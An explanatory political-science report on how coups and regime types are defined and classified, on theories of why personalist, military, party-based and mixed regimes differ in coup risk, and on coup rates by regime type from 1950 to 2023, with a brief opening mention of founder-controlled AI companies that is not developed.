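# Regime type, personalist rule and vulnerability to military coups, with a comparison to AI companies

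## Defining coups and classifying regimes

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or officials inside a state to remove its leader. A common view among political scientists is that coups are a far greater danger to mixed regimes, which combine democratic and authoritarian features, and to dictatorships dominated by one person than to consolidated democracies and dictatorships ruled by a party. If this is right, it may also be relevant to other organisations, including AI companies controlled by a single founder.

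To test the claim, a researcher needs a list of coups and a classification of regimes. Scholars have compiled several of each, using different coding rules, so any finding about coups and regimes depends partly on which list and classification the researcher uses.

### What counts as a coup

Much of the later research uses the list of coups in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters take power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to judging success by whether the plotters installed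 a government of their own choosing, because coup leaders nearly always profess democratic aims and nobody can check their motives.

An event counts as a coup only if its target is the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, and the episode does not count. A mutiny over pay or food is not a coup unless the mutineers move against the country's leader.

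A coup's perpetrators must come from inside the state, which distinguishes it from a revolution. Student protests in South Korea led to President Rhee's resignation in 1960, but nobody within the government tried to seize power. The same rule excludes the Tanzanian invasion that ended Idi Amin's rule in Uganda in 1979. Foreign help does not disqualify an event. The CIA was involved in the Iranian coup of 1953, but Iranians carried it out. The perpetrators do not have to be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because the army did not rally to him. Powell and Thyne point out that a list of purely military coups would omit cases like Dia's and so overrepresent successful coups, since civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds.

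Whether an assassination counts as a coup depends on who carries it out. The killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 counts because it was part of a conspiracy within the state. Powell and Thyne exclude the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in 1994 because they attribute it to people outside the government.

Because a coup must be illegal, political pressure and lawful removals don't count. In 2008, for example, a Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, which was legal. Self-coups, in which a sitting leader unlawfully seizes extra power, don't count either, because no one is trying to remove the leader. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of them from their list.

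Plots and rumours do not count, because a coup attempt has to be overt. Governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate plots as an excuse for arrests and emergency rule. A coup does not have to be violent, and most are bloodless.

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events and investigated 1,259 of them individually. Under these rules, they rejected nearly two-thirds of those, most often because they found no trace of the event, because nobody had openly tried to take power, or because the event was really rebel fighting. They relied heavily on Western newspapers and news agencies, and they warn that they may have missed failed attempts in countries with few foreign reporters. They checked for bias by region and year and found none that was significant, but they did not check by regime type. A closed dictatorship could plausibly hide a failed coup more easily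 than a democracy could.

### Reshuffling coups and regime-change coups

Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* distinguishes reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the ruling group and its rules, from regime-change coups, which remove the leader, the ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders. In a reshuffling coup in Argentina in June 1970, the heads of the armed forces removed General Juan Carlos Onganía and installed another general, Roberto Levingston. They removed Levingston the following year, but officers ruled throughout. In Egypt's regime-change coup of 1952, officers overthrew the king and ended the dynasty's rule.

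Reshuffling coups tend to come from within the ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps a leader in power and who have a say in policy and appointments. They want a different leader and intend to keep their own positions. Regime-change coups tend to come from people who hold posts in the army or government but have no share in real power. Kim and Sudduth classify 117 of the 310 coup attempts against dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 as reshuffling and 193 as regime-change. The distinction has little use for democracies, where a successful coup interrupts the democratic process and so changes the regime.

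Successful coups are fairly easy to classify as regime changes or reshuffles, because the coder can see who governed afterwards. For a failed coup, the coder has to judge what the plotters would have done. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* sets out rules for this and describes some of the judgements as subjective. For example, the coders count an attempt by junior officers against a civilian dictator as regime change. They do the same for an attempt by officers from an ethnic group with little or no share in power, unless there is evidence that ethnicity played no part. In Haiti in 1970, Colonel Octave Cayard shelled the presidential palace from three coast guard ships. The coders classed this as attempted regime change, largely because President Duvalier had sidelined Cayard's branch of the forces. In 1989 four officers kidnapped General Prosper Avril, Haiti's military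 ruler, and the coders classed the attempt as a reshuffle.

The appendix also uses a narrower definition of a coup, which requires at least one plotter to be a serving member of the armed or security forces. Its table of reshuffling coups still lists Habyarimana as the leader ousted in Rwanda on 7 April 1994. Careful coders can classify the same events differently, and Powell and Thyne use Habyarimana's death as their example of an assassination that was not a coup.

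### Four ways to classify a regime

Political scientists sort governments in at least four well-known ways, and each suits a different question.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, classify regimes by the group that holds power. They define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies, and the rule that matters most to them determines which group leaders can come from. In a party-based regime (they say "dominant-party"), a ruling party controls access to office and shapes policy. In a military regime, a group of officers does so, and the leader has to consult them. In a monarchy, a royal family has that control. In a personalist regime, the leader controls appointments and policy, and neither a party nor the officer corps can check the leader. They also include hybrids of the party, military and personalist types,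 and a few rarer categories, such as the oligarchy of South Africa before 1994, which held competitive elections but denied most of the population the vote.

Their coders date a dictatorship from the day a leader takes power by undemocratic means, or from the day an elected government limits competition in later elections, for instance by arresting opposition politicians. A dictatorship can also begin when the military bans popular parties or dictates policy behind an elected government. It ends when the incumbents lose a competitive election and the winner takes office, when they are ousted by force and replaced by a group that follows different rules, or when they change the basic rules themselves. The list contains 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, covering 4,587 country-years. A country-year, the usual unit of analysis in this research, is one country observed for one year.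 The list leaves out countries with fewer than a million people, so the Seychelles, which had a coup in 1977, appears in the coup data but has no regime label.

Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, classify countries with contested elections as democracies and all others as dictatorships. If a ruling party has never lost an election and handed over power, they treat the country as a dictatorship, because nobody can know whether the party would leave office if it lost. They then classify dictatorships by their ruler, as monarchic, military or civilian. A ruler who has ever been a military officer counts as military.

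Polity, a data project, scores each country every year on a 21-point scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The score combines judgements about how leaders reach office, how open political competition is and how far other institutions limit the executive. Countries scoring from −5 to 5 are conventionally called anocracies, and statistical studies usually use this category to represent mixed regimes. Many combinations of features can produce a score near zero, so anocracies need not share a common structure of government.

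V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to rate hundreds of specific features, such as the freedom of the press or the independence of the courts. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being harsher than others and combines the ratings into indices, most of which run from 0 to 1. Researchers also use these indices to sort countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies.

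Uganda under Idi Amin, who overthrew President Milton Obote in January 1971 and ruled until 1979, shows how far these schemes can part ways.

| Scheme | What the coders judge | Uganda under Amin |
|---|---|---|
| Geddes and colleagues | Which group chooses leaders and shapes policy | Personalist dictatorship, and a new regime from 1971 |
| Cheibub and colleagues | Whether contested elections decide who governs; in dictatorships, the ruler's background | Military dictatorship |
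| Polity | Competition and limits on the executive, from −10 to 10 | Autocracy, with a score much like Obote's |
| V-Dem | Many separate features, rated by experts | Closed autocracy, since Amin held no national elections |

All four classify Amin's Uganda as undemocratic, but they differ on what kind of dictatorship it was and whether the coup changed the regime. Cheibub and colleagues classify it as military because Amin was a general. Geddes and colleagues classify it as personalist because he had shut most of the army out of decisions. A coup attempt against Amin therefore counts as one against a military regime in the first data set and against a personalist regime in the second. Such differences are not rare, since Cheibub and colleagues count more than twice as many country-years of military rule as Geddes and colleagues do. The 1971 coup moved power from a party to an army officer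 and from one set of ethnic groups to another, but the Polity score hardly changed because neither Obote nor Amin faced much restraint.

Estimates of how long dictatorships last also depend on the scheme. Geddes and colleagues find that the median autocratic regime survives 14 years. The median time a country stays below the democratic range of the Polity scale is longer, at 28 years, because one dictatorship often follows another with no democracy in between. Bolivia's rulers from 1964 to 1979 had military backgrounds, so the period would count as one long military regime if regimes were classified by the leader's background. Geddes and colleagues divide it into three regimes, the last under the personal control of Hugo Banzer.

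In the claim about coup-prone governments, "mixed" comes from scales like Polity and "personalist" comes from the scheme of Geddes and colleagues, and a country can be both at once. Geddes and colleagues report that military and personalist dictatorships usually score somewhat higher on Polity than party dictatorships and monarchies do, and that some regimes they class as dictatorships score fairly high. If a study finds more coups in the middle of the Polity scale, part of the reason may be the military and personalist dictatorships that score there. A "consolidated" democracy is one in which the main political forces have come to accept elections and limits on the executive. None of the four schemes codes that acceptance directly, so researchers tend to substitute a high score or a long run of democratic years. The second substitute is partly circular, because a coup ends a democracy's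 run of years.

### Labels and yearly scores

Geddes and colleagues give each regime one label for its entire duration. They classify China as a party-based regime from 1949 onward, under both Mao Zedong and Hu Jintao, although Mao had far more personal power than Hu. The label correctly describes the regime's structure but omits how much the leader's personal power rose and fell.

A personalism index fills that gap by scoring each year how much power a dictator has taken from the ruling coalition. The score can rise after a purge and fall when a weaker successor takes over, so a party-based regime can score high in one decade and low in the next.

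The two measures support different kinds of inference. With fixed labels, a researcher mostly compares different countries, such as Uganda under Amin and Mexico under its long-ruling party. Those countries also differ in wealth, history and other ways that could explain why one has more coups than the other. With a yearly score, the researcher can follow a single regime and see whether coups become more or less likely as its leader gathers power. Personalist regimes could have more coups on average than party-based ones even if an individual dictator becomes safer from coups as he gathers power, so evidence for one pattern is not evidence for the other.

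### How often coups happen

The Powell and Thyne data record 491 coup attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. That period covers more than 12,000 country-years, so there were about four attempts and two successful coups per 100 country-years.

Newer figures barely change the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts it at more than 490, and the news site NoonPost gives 492, including 220 in Africa. Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and say substantial revisions to the data are coming. The Niger case is borderline under the definition. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) describes a mutiny by aggrieved soldiers that loyal forces put down with help from Russian troops.

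A broader definition produces a much larger number. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies leaves 880, still well above the Powell and Thyne figure. The Cline Center's earlier starting date can explain only a small part of the gap, so coup rates from the two sources are not interchangeable.

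Coup attempts have also declined over time, which the average of four per 100 does not show. They peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Powell and Thyne had counted 457 attempts by the end of 2010, or between seven and eight a year. The total of 491 by 2023 implies fewer than three a year since then, assuming later corrections did not much change the older entries. Unless researchers account for the period, a regime type that was common in the 1960s will therefore appear more prone to coups than one that spread after 1990, even if the two are equally fragile.

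Studies of these rates often use odds ratios and statistical control. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the yearly chance of a coup attempt in one group is 4 per cent, the odds are 1 to 24. A second group with an odds ratio of 2 relative to the first has odds of 1 to 12, or a chance of just under 8 per cent. Statistical control means comparing country-years that are alike in other measured respects, such as income or the number of recent coups, so that differences in these are not mistaken for an effect of the regime. It cannot remove the influence of unmeasured factors, such as how much the officers in an army trust one another.

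## Theories of why regimes differ in coup risk

Most theories of coup risk start with the insiders who could carry out a coup, such as generals, ministers and party bosses. Of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, 205 were removed by coups, according to figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013). The rest lost power through popular uprisings, transitions to democracy, assassinations or foreign interventions. A theory therefore has to explain why insiders turn on the leader in some regimes and stay loyal in others.

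### The plotter's choice

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, borrow a rule from the economics of crime. A potential plotter compares the expected value of an attempt with the value of leaving things as they are. An attempt is worth making if

p × B + (1 − p) × C > S

where p is the chance of success, B is the payoff from success, C is the payoff from failure and S is the value of the status quo to the plotter. C is a negative number, because failed plotters risk prison, exile or death. Solving for p gives the chance of success that plotters need: p must exceed (S − C) / (B − C).

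Suppose, for illustration, that a successful coup is worth 10 to the plotters, a failed one −10 and the status quo 0. A coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success, p, is above 0.5. If a ruling party offers the same people promotions worth 4 for staying loyal, p must be above 0.7, so a coup becomes less attractive even though it is no less likely to succeed.

Now suppose there is no such party and the leader hoards power. Whoever replaces him will inherit more, so B rises to 20, and a coup is worth attempting if p is above one third. But a leader who hoards power often purges capable officers too. If the purges lower p to 0.2, an attempt has an expected value of −4 and is no longer worthwhile. Harsher punishment also deters plotters. If B is 20 and C is −30, they need p above 0.6. Personal rule can therefore raise or lower coup risk, depending on whether the larger gain from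 seizing power outweighs the lower chance of success and any harsher punishment for failure.

Gassebner and colleagues sort other scholars' proposed causes of coups by the part of the rule they affect. B is larger where control of the state brings control of wealth, such as oil or minerals, or where the government has just cut a military budget that new rulers could restore. C is worse under repressive autocracies. Most of the proposed causes affect p. Weak political institutions raise p, and so does a recent coup, because it shows that plotters can coordinate. Leaders try to lower p by coup-proofing, for instance by splitting the army into units that cannot easily conspire together.

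About half of coup attempts succeed, which seems high for such a dangerous undertaking. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* attributes this to selection, because plotters rarely move without some assurance of success and the data therefore contain few hopeless attempts. Where insiders need a probability of success, p, above 0.7 before they act, there may be very few attempts, but most should succeed, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a regime is fragile.

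### Officers, party members and a dictator's circle

A coup needs many participants, so coup risk depends heavily on what each insider expects the others to do. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) argues that officers, party members and the circle around a personalist ruler have different reasons to split or stay together.

In this account, most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the armed forces than about who governs. They most fear one part of the army fighting another. Geddes models their decision as a coordination game between two factions. In the example below, most officers want to stay in the barracks and a minority want to seize power.

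| What the factions do | Payoff to the majority | Payoff to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay in the barracks | 5 | 4 |
| Both intervene | 4 | 5 |
| Only the minority intervenes, and fails | 3 | −20 |
| Only the majority intervenes, and succeeds | 0 | −10 |

Each military faction does better by going along with the other, even against its own preference, than by acting alone. A small group can exploit this by moving first. If it seizes the palace, the broadcasters and the main garrisons, other officers may conclude that the coup will succeed and join it.

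In Spain in 1981, plotters seized parliament and expected King Juan Carlos and the rest of the officer corps to accept the result. Instead, the king telephoned senior commanders and said he would resist. Some officers stayed out of the coup because they were loyal to him, and others because they now expected most of their colleagues to stay out. Geddes thinks the coup might well have succeeded if the plotters had cut off the king's access to telephones and television.

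The same logic makes military regimes fragile. Most officers will follow a credible first move, whether it replaces one general with another or returns the army to the barracks. Officers can usually resume their careers under a civilian government, so many prefer to give up power when factional conflict threatens the army's unity. Geddes finds that coups are fairly common in military regimes, but most are reshuffling coups, which change only the leader.

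Party members want to hold office and, unlike soldiers, have no barracks to return to. When both factions of a ruling party hold office, Geddes gives the leader's faction a payoff of 10 and its rival 8. If the leader's faction excludes its rival, the payoffs fall to 9 and 3, and if everyone loses office, both get 0. Neither side gains from a split, so ruling parties tend to bring critics in, and most members sit out leadership struggles until somebody wins. Excluding a rival is also dangerous in this model, because a minority faction would get 5 as a legal opposition after the party lost power, but gets only 3 when its own party shuts it out.

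A personalist ruler's circle depends on the ruler for money and protection. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) describes a game in which the leader's faction moves first and decides whether to share the spoils with a rival faction or hoard them. The rival faction then either supports the leader or plots. Members of the leader's faction get more when fewer people divide the spoils, so the leader gives the rivals barely enough to keep them from plotting.

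The payoff rule shows how easily this arrangement can fail. With B at 20, C at −10 and p at 0.4, an attempt is worth 2, and the leader has to give his rivals only slightly more than that. If he falls seriously ill and p rises to 0.6, an attempt is worth 8, and the old payments are too small to deter one. Geddes therefore expects a dictator's circle to stay loyal in normal times and to become dangerous when the leader is dying or can no longer pay.

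Geddes reports that personalist regimes end by coup more often than in any other way, while coups seldom end military or party-based regimes. This does not give the yearly risk of a coup, because a military regime can survive several reshuffling coups. In the same study, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and party-based regimes almost 23. These lifespans do not measure coup risk either, since military rulers often leave power through negotiation.

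Geddes's classification may also make personalist rule look safer, compared with military rule, than it is for a leader who is still trying to establish it. When a regime changed character over time, she classified it by its later and usually more stable period. An officer who seized power and then took full personal control therefore counts as a personalist ruler from the start, while one whom colleagues overthrew before he could do so is more likely to count as part of a military regime.

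### How parties and legislatures make promises credible

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, agrees with Geddes that party-based regimes are more durable than military ones. Geddes explains this by assuming that officers and party politicians want different things, whereas Magaloni assumes that all dictators want to stay in office and keep as much of the spoils as they can. On this view, regimes differ in whether the leader can make promises that insiders believe.

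A dictator may offer a rival a government post in return for loyalty. But if the rival accepts and stops building a following of his own, he can no longer threaten the dictator, who can then take the post back. A rival who foresees this has a reason to keep conspiring. Bribes do not solve the problem, because a rival strong enough to win can take the money and attack anyway. A seat in the legislature does not solve it either if the dictator can ignore or expel whoever holds it.

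A party can solve this problem if the leader gives up control over who gets which office. Members who stay loyal then have a reasonable chance of rising to better posts, provided they expect the party to last. In the earlier example, promotions worth 4 raised the necessary p to 0.7. If insiders think there is only an even chance that they will get those promotions, the promotions are worth 2 to them and the necessary p drops to 0.6. Members may still believe the promise after a few purges, but if purges are frequent, they learn that loyalty does not protect them.

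Senior officials need a further incentive to stay loyal, since they have few better posts left to gain. Magaloni argues that regular succession provides one, as in Mexico, where rivals could wait for a presidency that changed hands every six years. Multiparty elections can also reduce the appeal of violence, even when the ruling party nearly always wins. A discontented faction can leave the party and run against the leader, so the leader has to offer it more to stay.

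*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) puts more weight on force. A dictator can use his position to take power from the ruling coalition, and its members try to deter him by threatening a coup. That threat still restrains the leader in a "contested" dictatorship, but in an "established" one he has gathered so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

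*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that even when the threat of a coup is what restrains a dictator, a council or legislature is useful because it gives the dictator's allies information. In the model, the spoils of office are sometimes plentiful and sometimes disappear in a crisis. Allies who receive nothing cannot tell whether the money has run out or the dictator is cheating them, and their only remedy is rebellion. Regular meetings under known rules let them check, and they can also see if the dictator breaks the rules or stops holding the meetings. As a result, fewer rebellions start from a mistaken suspicion.

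This works only as long as the allies could overthrow the dictator. Boix and Svolik expect him to abandon the institutions if the balance of power shifts far enough in his favour. So party-based and personalist regimes may have similarly few coups, because powerful insiders are content in a party-based regime and discontented insiders are powerless in a personalist one. But the party-based regime should cope better with a leader's illness or death.

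The power-sharing argument applies only to people inside the ruling coalition, who can expect promotion or a voice in decisions, and not to a colonel from an excluded ethnic group, for example. Parties and legislatures should therefore deter reshuffling coups better than regime-change coups, which are most of the attempts in Kim and Sudduth's data. The argument also doesn't explain where strong parties come from, as Magaloni acknowledges. She expects dictators to find it harder to build a stable party when their opponents are strong and ideologically distant. Party-based regimes may therefore have fewer coups partly because parties form more easily where opponents are weaker and ideologically closer.

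### Why dictators purge when they are safe

If weakening the elite is dangerous, it is puzzling that any dictator manages it. Many scholars have argued that purges are most common among leaders who face the greatest threat of a coup. Sudduth (2016) objects in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that a purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Uganda, for example, Amin seized power after Obote tried to undermine him as army commander. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army removed Sharif within a day.

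An officer who expects to lose his post and perhaps his freedom values the status quo at much less than 0. If he values it at −8, with B at 10 and C at −10 as in the first example, an attempt is worthwhile under the payoff rule whenever p is above 0.1.

Sudduth argues that dictators avoid provoking a coup by purging when their rivals are temporarily weak. In the model, the elite compares its chance of success now with its chance after a purge. Suppose the chance is 0.2 today and would recover to 0.5 if the dictator did nothing. He can purge enough people to keep it at 0.2. The elite then gains nothing by striking immediately, when an attempt would probably fail. If the elite is at its strongest today, a purge would give it a strong reason to act before its position worsens, so the dictator does better to leave it alone.

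One such period of weakness comes just after a successful coup. Everyone has just seen that the new leader has enough armed support to overthrow a government, so few officers will join a plot against him. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three members of the group that had installed him. One of them later attempted a coup, but it failed because other officers refused to join.

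To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military and security officials under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other dictators to lose office in one during roughly their first three years, and more likely to carry out purges during roughly their first six. In a second test, leaders purged more often when the estimated risk of a successful coup was below the usual level for their country. That estimate depends partly on how the leader took power and how long he had held it, so the two tests are not fully independent.

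The theory also conflicts with the assumption, made by Svolik and others in the power-sharing literature, that a dictator can weaken his allies only when they cannot see what he is doing. Sudduth points out that many purges are public. Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting.

Purges may make a leader safer, but if Sudduth is right, leaders who are already safe also find it easier to purge. The fact that powerful dictators face few coups therefore does not show, on its own, how much of their safety came from purges.

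Sudduth's argument is compatible with Magaloni's, because a purge can reduce both insiders' means of staging a coup and their rewards for loyalty. For example, insiders in a party-based regime might need a chance of success, p, above 0.7 to attempt a coup, but have only 0.5. If the leader purges the elite and hoards power, the threshold might fall to one third and p to 0.2. He is still safe, but the gap between p and the threshold has shrunk from 0.2 to about 0.13, so a smaller shock would be enough to make a coup worthwhile.

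### Democracies and mixed regimes

Democratic leaders cannot easily jail or dismiss potential rivals. Bell (2016), in *Coup d'État and Democracy*, argues that this has two opposing effects. Rivals who do not fear repression value the status quo more and have less reason to strike first. But a leader who cannot repress them is also less able to stop a coup once it starts, which raises its probability of success. Bell concludes that limits on the executive do not make attempts less frequent, though attempts against democracies are much more likely to succeed than those against civilian-led dictatorships.

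That conclusion seems to conflict with the common view that consolidated democracies are very safe from coups. Part of the explanation may be that a democracy can limit its executive without being consolidated. A new democracy can have a tightly constrained president while many officers and politicians still consider a coup an acceptable way to change the government. In a consolidated democracy, plotters must expect soldiers, officials and the public to disobey them, which lowers p. The losers of an election can also hope to win the next one, so they have more to lose from a coup.

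Gassebner and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether democracies are less exposed to coups than autocracies. Some scholars think they are, because they have more legitimacy. Critics reply that autocrats can spend more on preventing coups. Gassebner and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

These arguments suggest why mixed regimes might be more exposed to coups than either consolidated democracies or full autocracies. A government that manipulates elections has a weaker claim to obedience than a consolidated democracy, and its opponents have less reason to wait for the next vote. It may also tolerate an independent press, opposition parties and some judicial checks, which make it harder to watch and purge potential plotters. Insiders would then have both a motive for a coup and a fair chance of success.

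One weakness of this argument is that not all mixed regimes lack legitimacy and effective repression. Some have popular leaders, and some have security services as capable as those of a closed dictatorship. Magaloni's account of multiparty elections also suggests that they can reduce coup risk, because a rival who can leave the party and run for office has a safer option than a coup. The argument therefore fits a weakly organised government with disputed elections much better than a dominant party that holds regular ones. Some countries may also pass through the middle of the democracy scale during a political crisis, and the crisis could cause both the mixed institutions and the coup.

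The table shows what each theory implies about coup attempts and their success. Some authors discuss only one of the two, so several entries are inferred from their reasoning about the other.

| Theory | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Different interests of officers, party members and a dictator's circle (Geddes) | Common in military regimes, mostly as reshuffling coups; rare in party-based regimes; in personalist regimes, more likely when the leader is ill or cannot pay supporters | Likely when the first movers convince other officers that most will follow; unlikely against a healthy personalist ruler |
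| Credible promises of promotion (Magaloni) | Fewer where a lasting party controls appointments; more after heavy purging | No clear prediction |
| Power-sharing backed by force (Svolik; Boix and Svolik) | Fewer where allies can monitor the leader and credibly threaten him; also few once he is too strong to threaten | Likely while allies remain strong; unlikely against an established dictator |
| Purges in periods of safety (Sudduth) | Few in response to purges of a temporarily weak elite; likely if the leader moves against a strong one | Unlikely just after a coup brings a leader to power; more likely later if the elite recovers |
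| Limits on a democratic executive (Bell) | About as frequent against democracies as against civilian-led dictatorships | More likely against democracies |
| Weak legitimacy combined with weak repression | More in mixed regimes than in consolidated democracies or highly repressive dictatorships | More likely in mixed regimes, because fewer people defend the government and it is less able to disrupt plots |

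## Comparing coup rates across countries and regime types

The simplest way to test these theories is to divide the number of coup attempts against each kind of regime by the number of years such regimes have existed. Zhu (2024) did this in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, part of a doctoral project at the University of Essex. Zhu matched Powell and Thyne's list of coups to REIGN, a data set on political leaders that uses the regime labels of Geddes and colleagues and adds democracies.

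### Attempts against each kind of regime

The table gives Zhu's counts for 1950 to 2023. A ratio of 1 means that a regime type's share of coup attempts equals its share of country-years.

| Regime type | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Ratio | Attempts per 100 country-years | Successful coups per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.6% | 22.4% | 4.0 | 17.2 | 8.3 |
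| Other | 2.8% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Personalist | 13.0% | 23.0% | 1.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Party-based | 22.6% | 16.7% | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Monarchy | 9.3% | 5.1% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Democracy | 46.7% | 24.8% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Personalist regimes have more than twice as many coup attempts per year as party-based regimes and more than three times as many as democracies, so the common claim is right to that extent. But military regimes have the highest rate, more than twice that of personalist regimes, and a list of coup-prone governments is incomplete without them.

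The order is the same for successful coups because success rates vary little, from 44 per cent in personalist regimes to 56 per cent in monarchies. Personalist rulers survive a slightly larger share of the attempts against them.

These figures are rates, not probabilities, because a country can have several attempts in one year. Gassebner and colleagues found that 14 per cent of coups happen in a country that has already had one that year. A military regime's chance of facing at least one attempt in a given year is therefore somewhat below 17 per cent.

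The rates also depend on how Zhu grouped the regimes. Zhu counts a hybrid of military and personalist rule as military, and a hybrid of party and personalist rule as party-based. The personalist group therefore contains only unmixed cases, and some coups in the military row were against officers who had already taken a good deal of power from their colleagues. The "Other" group, which contains governments that fit none of the labels, has a high rate but covers only 322 country-years.

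The eleven countries with the most coup attempts account for 154 of the 491, or nearly a third. Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, while Mexico had none under its long-ruling party. If Bolivia and Argentina were prone to coups for reasons unrelated to military rule, the rate for military regimes overstates how much military rule raises the risk of a coup.

### Adjusting for wealth, violence and past coups

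Military regimes might have more coups simply because they tend to govern poorer or more violent countries. To allow for this, Zhu used a statistical model with two linked equations. One estimates whether anyone attempts a coup in a given country and year, and the other whether the attempt succeeds.

Zhu links the two because plotters tend to wait for a reasonable chance of success, so a study of attempts alone would include only the occasions that plotters found promising.

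The equation for attempts is

probability of an attempt = Φ(a + b × regime type + c × other factors)

where a, b and c are numbers that the researcher estimates from the data, and Φ converts a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, −1 gives 16 per cent and −2 gives about 2 per cent. The equation for success has the same form. The model also lets the unmeasured influences on attempts and on success move together. A leader with an unreliable palace guard, for example, is both more likely to face an attempt and more likely to lose.

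The other factors are income per person, recent economic growth, political violence and the country's history of coups. One version of Zhu's model measures that history by the number of previous coups, and the other by whether the country has had a coup before and how many years have passed since the last one. Both versions cover 9,606 country-years between 1950 and 2019.

Among otherwise similar countries, the estimated yearly chance of a coup attempt is about 2.5 per cent under party-based rule, 5 per cent under personalist rule and 9.5 per cent under military rule in the version of the model that includes the number of previous coups. The gaps are much smaller in the version that includes the time since the last coup. The table compares each regime type with party-based regimes, which have a value of 1.

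| Regime type | Raw rate | Adjusted, using number of past coups | Adjusted, using time since last coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Personalist | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Monarchy | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Democracy | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Military regimes have the highest coup risk in both versions. The result for personalist regimes is less certain. Their risk is nearly double that of party-based regimes in one version but only 30 per cent higher in the other. That smaller difference is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, meaning that a gap that large would turn up by chance between 5 and 10 per cent of the time if the two regime types had equal risk.

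Democracies and monarchies have lower raw coup rates than party-based regimes, but their estimated risk is higher after the adjustment. Income probably explains much of this change, since many democracies are rich and several surviving monarchies have a lot of oil. The adjusted difference between democracies and party-based regimes is too small to distinguish from chance.

The results on whether coup attempts succeed are harder to trust. Attempts against military regimes appear more likely to succeed than attempts against party-based ones when the model includes the number of past coups, but the difference is no longer significant when it includes the time since the last coup instead. Neither version shows a clear difference for personalist regimes. Zhu also assumes that past coups affect whether plotters try but not whether they succeed, which seems doubtful because soldiers who have seen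 several governments fall may be quicker to abandon the next one.

Neither version controls for the period, so some of the apparent risk of military rule may be due to the 1960s and 1970s, when military rule was more common.

Zhu's finished thesis, *Leadership transitions and survival* (2025), focuses on leaders who overstay their terms rather than on coup attempts, but it describes coups as historically more common in military regimes. It also finds that military and personalist leaders are more likely to lose office than leaders of party-based regimes. That result covers more than coups, but it too puts party-based regimes at the lowest risk of the three.

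### Why a high rate does not prove that the regime causes coups

Many military regimes began with a coup, so they exist in countries where coups were already possible. Suppose one country has a 15 per cent chance of a coup attempt every year, whoever governs it, and another has a 1 per cent chance. Officers eventually take and keep power in the first country, while the second keeps its civilian government. A researcher would then record about 15 attempts per 100 country-years of military rule and far fewer under civilian rule, even though regime type had no effect in either country.

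A successful coup can also make the next one easier, because it shows that plotters can coordinate. Gassebner and colleagues found that a previous coup, especially a recent one, was among the most reliable predictors of another. A young military regime may therefore be at risk because of how it took power rather than because officers run it.

The same doubt applies to personalist regimes, since many of their leaders, including Amin, also came to power in coups. It applies less to party-based regimes, many of which grew out of independence movements or revolutions.

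The figures for military regimes also include reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but leave the officers as a group in power. Geddes found that most coups in military regimes are of this kind. A junta may use a coup to replace its leader when a ruling party could do so at a committee meeting. The coup rate for military regimes is therefore good evidence that individual military rulers are insecure, but weaker evidence that the officers as a group are likely to lose power.

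Controlling for past coups solves only part of the problem. Two countries with three past coups each can still differ in how divided their armies are or how much their politicians tolerate military intervention. Following one country as its regime type changes would be a better test, but Zhu's model does not do this.

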